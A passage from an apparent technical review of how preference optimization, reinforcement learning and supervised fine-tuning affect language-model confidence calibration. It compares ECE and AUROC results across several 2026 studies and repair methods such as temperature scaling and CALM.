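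Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a trained model favours chosen responses more strongly than raters do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all of its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. The experiment by He and colleagues makes this carry-over plausible. But Xiao and colleagues did not vary the degree of collapse to see whether ECE changed with it, so their own results are compatible with other explanations.

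The proposed fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the aligned model with cross-entropy on the correct option letters of 3,000 questions. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule for the event that matters here, which is which answer is correct. The alternative, temperature scaling, doesn't change the model's answers.

| Model | ECE before repair | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
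|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |

Fine-tuning reduced ECE to between 2.4% and 6.5% and did better than temperature scaling on every model. But temperature scaling was better on all four models when measured by class-wise ECE, which compares the probability of each option letter, including those the model did not choose, with how often that letter is correct. On ARC, which neither method had used, temperature scaling also had lower ordinary ECE on Vicuna and was about level with fine-tuning on Llama.

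A second version of the repair also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty on calibration error. It raised accuracy on the mixed test to 60% for Vicuna and 83% to 85% for the others, but its ECE, at 4.7% to 9.9%, was higher than the simpler version's. The accuracy gain did not carry over to new questions, since the two versions were about equally accurate on ARC.

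Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to a "non-calibratable regime", which lies above the highest accuracy that a model with zero ECE can reach. But a model with any accuracy can reach zero ECE by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Any such limit must therefore come from the architecture or the training method, not from high accuracy alone.

In the same experiments, likelihood ranking and confidence calibration were only loosely connected. Xiao and colleagues measured how often each model gave the preferred response in an UltraFeedback pair a higher probability than the rejected one. For Llama, fine-tuning cut ECE by almost 90%, but this share rose only from 73.0% to 74.6%. Vicuna ranked the responses correctly in just 23% of pairs, far worse than chance, although it had the lowest ECE of the four models before any repair.

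### Temperature scaling and CALM on unfamiliar questions

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the earlier study, used the same four models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* to test whether a calibration repair still works when the subject of the questions changes. Their method, CALM, has two nested steps. The inner step trains the model with cross-entropy, but scales and shifts each vocabulary token's logit by adjustable amounts. The outer step changes those amounts to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers.

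The outer step doesn't use correct answers, so it provides no measure of how much confidence is justified. Raising entropy improves an overconfident model's calibration up to a point, then makes the model underconfident. Jin and colleagues rely on the inner step to prevent this. They also chose each method's training settings by its ECE, subject to a limit on lost accuracy, so labels still influenced the final level of confidence.

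The table gives ECE on multiple-choice questions. "Matched" means the repair used the same kind of questions as the test, and "unmatched" means it used Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses.

| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling, matched | Temperature scaling, unmatched | Calibration-aware fine-tuning, matched | CALM, matched | CALM, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
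| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.239 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.245 | 0.253 | 0.082 |

With matched questions, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of these methods on all four models. A temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for Llama and Vicuna. A single temperature can undo ideal DPO training, but this result has limited practical value because real models need different temperatures for different kinds of question.

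CALM did best on three of the four models when the data did not match. Its largest improvement was on Mistral, where accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Jin and colleagues caution that results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs.

The results for calibration-aware fine-tuning conflict with the earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues brought ECE below 0.07 on every model, but in the new experiments it stayed near 0.24 and was worse than before this fine-tuning on three of the four models. Accuracy still rose, from 44.7% to 56.4% for Vicuna, which resembles the overfitting that Guo and colleagues described. The cause is uncertain because the two studies used different batch sizes, adapter sizes and other settings. Vicuna's ECE also differed before calibration-aware fine-tuning, at 0.142 in one study and 0.058 in the other. Evidently, training with a proper scoring rule for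 a few passes over a small dataset does not guarantee calibration.

Jin and colleagues also tested open-ended questions. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used each group's share of the samples as confidence, which estimates the total probability of all responses that reach that answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the average ECE of the four aligned models fell from 0.085 to 0.067 after CALM trained them on a different question set. Mistral, which had the worst ECE on option letters (0.335), had an ECE of only 0.074 on TriviaQA. These two values are not strictly comparable because both the questions and the source of confidence differ, and there are no figures from before preference training. Still, the results suggest that a model can assign extreme probabilities to option letters and yet show reasonable variety in its sampled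 answers.

### One model trained three ways

Xie and colleagues measured how supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data change a model's own confidence on standard benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-4B with each method separately for 1,600 steps on 35,000 examples from seven tasks. On four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the normalised answer probability. On three generation tasks, they had the model check its own answer and used the normalised probability of "Yes".

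| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Both did much worse than supervised fine-tuning. But compared with the starting model, both lowered ECE, GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, and only DPO's AUROC fits the claim of degradation. The table therefore gives mixed support to the view that DPO worsens calibration, but it doesn't show that DPO made the model's confidence more appropriate either.

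Results for each task explain much of this. Xie and colleagues report average confidence in ten equal groups of answers, and the mean of these averages is the task's mean confidence. Each cell shows the value before and after DPO.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 84.4, 89.2 | 99.4, 99.7 | 0.149, 0.105 | 0.817, 0.761 |
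| CommonsenseQA | 78.2, 81.8 | 97.9, 99.0 | 0.196, 0.172 | 0.803, 0.803 |
| AG News (sorting articles by topic) | 85.6, 89.5 | 98.8, 99.7 | 0.132, 0.101 | 0.750, 0.751 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence ending) | 79.6, 89.4 | 97.8, 99.4 | 0.182, 0.100 | 0.809, 0.850 |
| GSM8K | 92.5, 93.8 | 99.3, 98.5 | 0.069, 0.047 | 0.773, 0.629 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2, 53.3 | 72.1, 52.9 | 0.255, 0.172 | 0.829, 0.851 |
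| TriviaQA with retrieved documents | 72.7, 72.0 | 82.1, 73.0 | 0.158, 0.123 | 0.863, 0.850 |

On the four classification tasks, DPO raised mean confidence, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank. After training, nine tenths of the answers on each task had a confidence that rounds to 1.000. The idealised calculations predict this pattern for a small β, and Xie and colleagues used 0.05. ECE fell only because more of these near-certain answers were right.

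Xie and colleagues give this explanation for the overall fall in DPO's ECE, but it fails on TriviaQA, where accuracy dropped slightly, the model became less confident on average, and ECE still fell by a third. Mean confidence there was 52.9%, almost equal to the accuracy of 53.3%, but ECE was 0.172 because underconfidence on some answers offset overconfidence on others in the mean. Confidence was essentially 0 for the lowest 40% of answers, although 14% to 27% of them were right, and essentially 1 for the top half, of which between 62% and 90% were right. A temperature above 1 would reduce both errors.

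The fall in average AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K. On the other six tasks together, the average changed by only 0.001. So DPO did not generally make confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers in this experiment.

The experiment's design limits what we can learn from it about preference optimization in practice. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, so its confidence was extreme and DPO had little room to raise it further. A calibrated starting model would be a better test. The pairs also did not record anyone's preferences. In the classification tasks, the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label. In the generation tasks, the rejected response was an empty string, which teaches a model little about which of two real answers is better. The empty strings might explain the low AUROC on GSM8K, although TriviaQA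 used them too and shows no comparable drop.

The data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, with the right "Yes" or "No" as the chosen response. DPO therefore used correctness labels to train the model on the same tokens that supplied its confidence on the generation tasks. Ordinary preference data contain no such signal. The lower ECE on TriviaQA may well come from these pairs, in which case it is weak evidence of how DPO affects calibration when trained on human preferences.

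Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and correct labels, with a log loss, produced many more intermediate confidence values. These matter when a system acts on confidence, as in one Xie and colleagues built that looks up documents only when confidence is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of TriviaQA questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

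### How general the advantage of supervised training is

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar contrast between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. Supervised training reduced ECE to about 7% on CommonsenseQA and 4% on a content moderation dataset, and it also improved calibration on data unlike the training set. GRPO left most predictions with a confidence near 1, and its small reduction in ECE came largely from better accuracy. The accuracy results were less consistent across studies than the calibration results. GRPO was more accurate here, by 3% on average, but supervised training was more accurate in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

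Supervised fine-tuning does not always improve calibration, however. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked 12 ways of computing confidence for six models on three datasets. Calibration worsened between the first and last epochs of supervised training in 110 of the 216 combinations, though only two of these changes were statistically significant. The best-calibrated score also changed with the number of epochs. Together with the failed repairs in the CALM experiments, this suggests that the large improvement on Qwen3-4B depends on the training data, the source of confidence and when training stops.

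Whether reinforcement learning causes overconfidence depends on the reward and on details of the algorithm. In a synthetic test of probability predictions by Bereket and Leskovec, GRPO had an ECE of 0.239 and an AUROC of 0.750. PPO, and GRPO without division by the standard deviation, both had an ECE below 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.823. Accuracy was 75.1% in every case. Xie and colleagues argue that methods such as PPO and GRPO cause overconfidence because they maximize reward instead of matching frequencies. But all the methods in this test maximize reward, so doing that does not by itself prevent calibrated predictions when the reward scores the predicted probability.

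### Likelihood and correctness in current models

Sequence-likelihood calibration (SLiC) aims to make better responses more likely. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whether likelihood already indicates which responses are correct, using Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, six benchmarks and eight decoding methods (ways of choosing text from a model's probabilities). They compared likelihood with correctness both across questions and among responses to the same question, but did not test models trained with SLiC.

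Across the questions in a dataset, responses to which a model assigned higher probability were usually correct more often, especially on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. This correlation was mostly positive for post-trained models (post-training includes instruction tuning and preference optimization). For base models, which had only been pretrained, it was more mixed, and it was often clearly negative on a test of following formatting instructions. The correlation also tended to be stronger where a model was more accurate.

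A correlation measures something closer to AUROC than to ECE, so this result does not necessarily contradict the usual finding that base models are better calibrated. Response length may account for part of the correlation, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions and longer texts have lower total probabilities.

Among responses to the same prompt, the relationship between likelihood and correctness mostly disappeared. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each prompt and correlated each response's likelihood with its correctness. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where the average was positive. They were somewhat higher for prompts that the model answered correctly more often. The responses were sampled at a low temperature, which favours likely texts and may have hidden differences that a wider range of responses would reveal.

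SLiC tries to improve this ordering of responses within a prompt, and the results suggest that current models could still get much better at it. The results also show that likelihood can help predict correctness across questions, where confidence calibration applies, while failing to rank the responses to any one question.

Changing the decoding method or its settings to produce likelier text did not reliably improve accuracy either. When Zenn and Geiping combined several sampled answers by vote, giving every sample the same weight generally worked better than giving likelier samples more.
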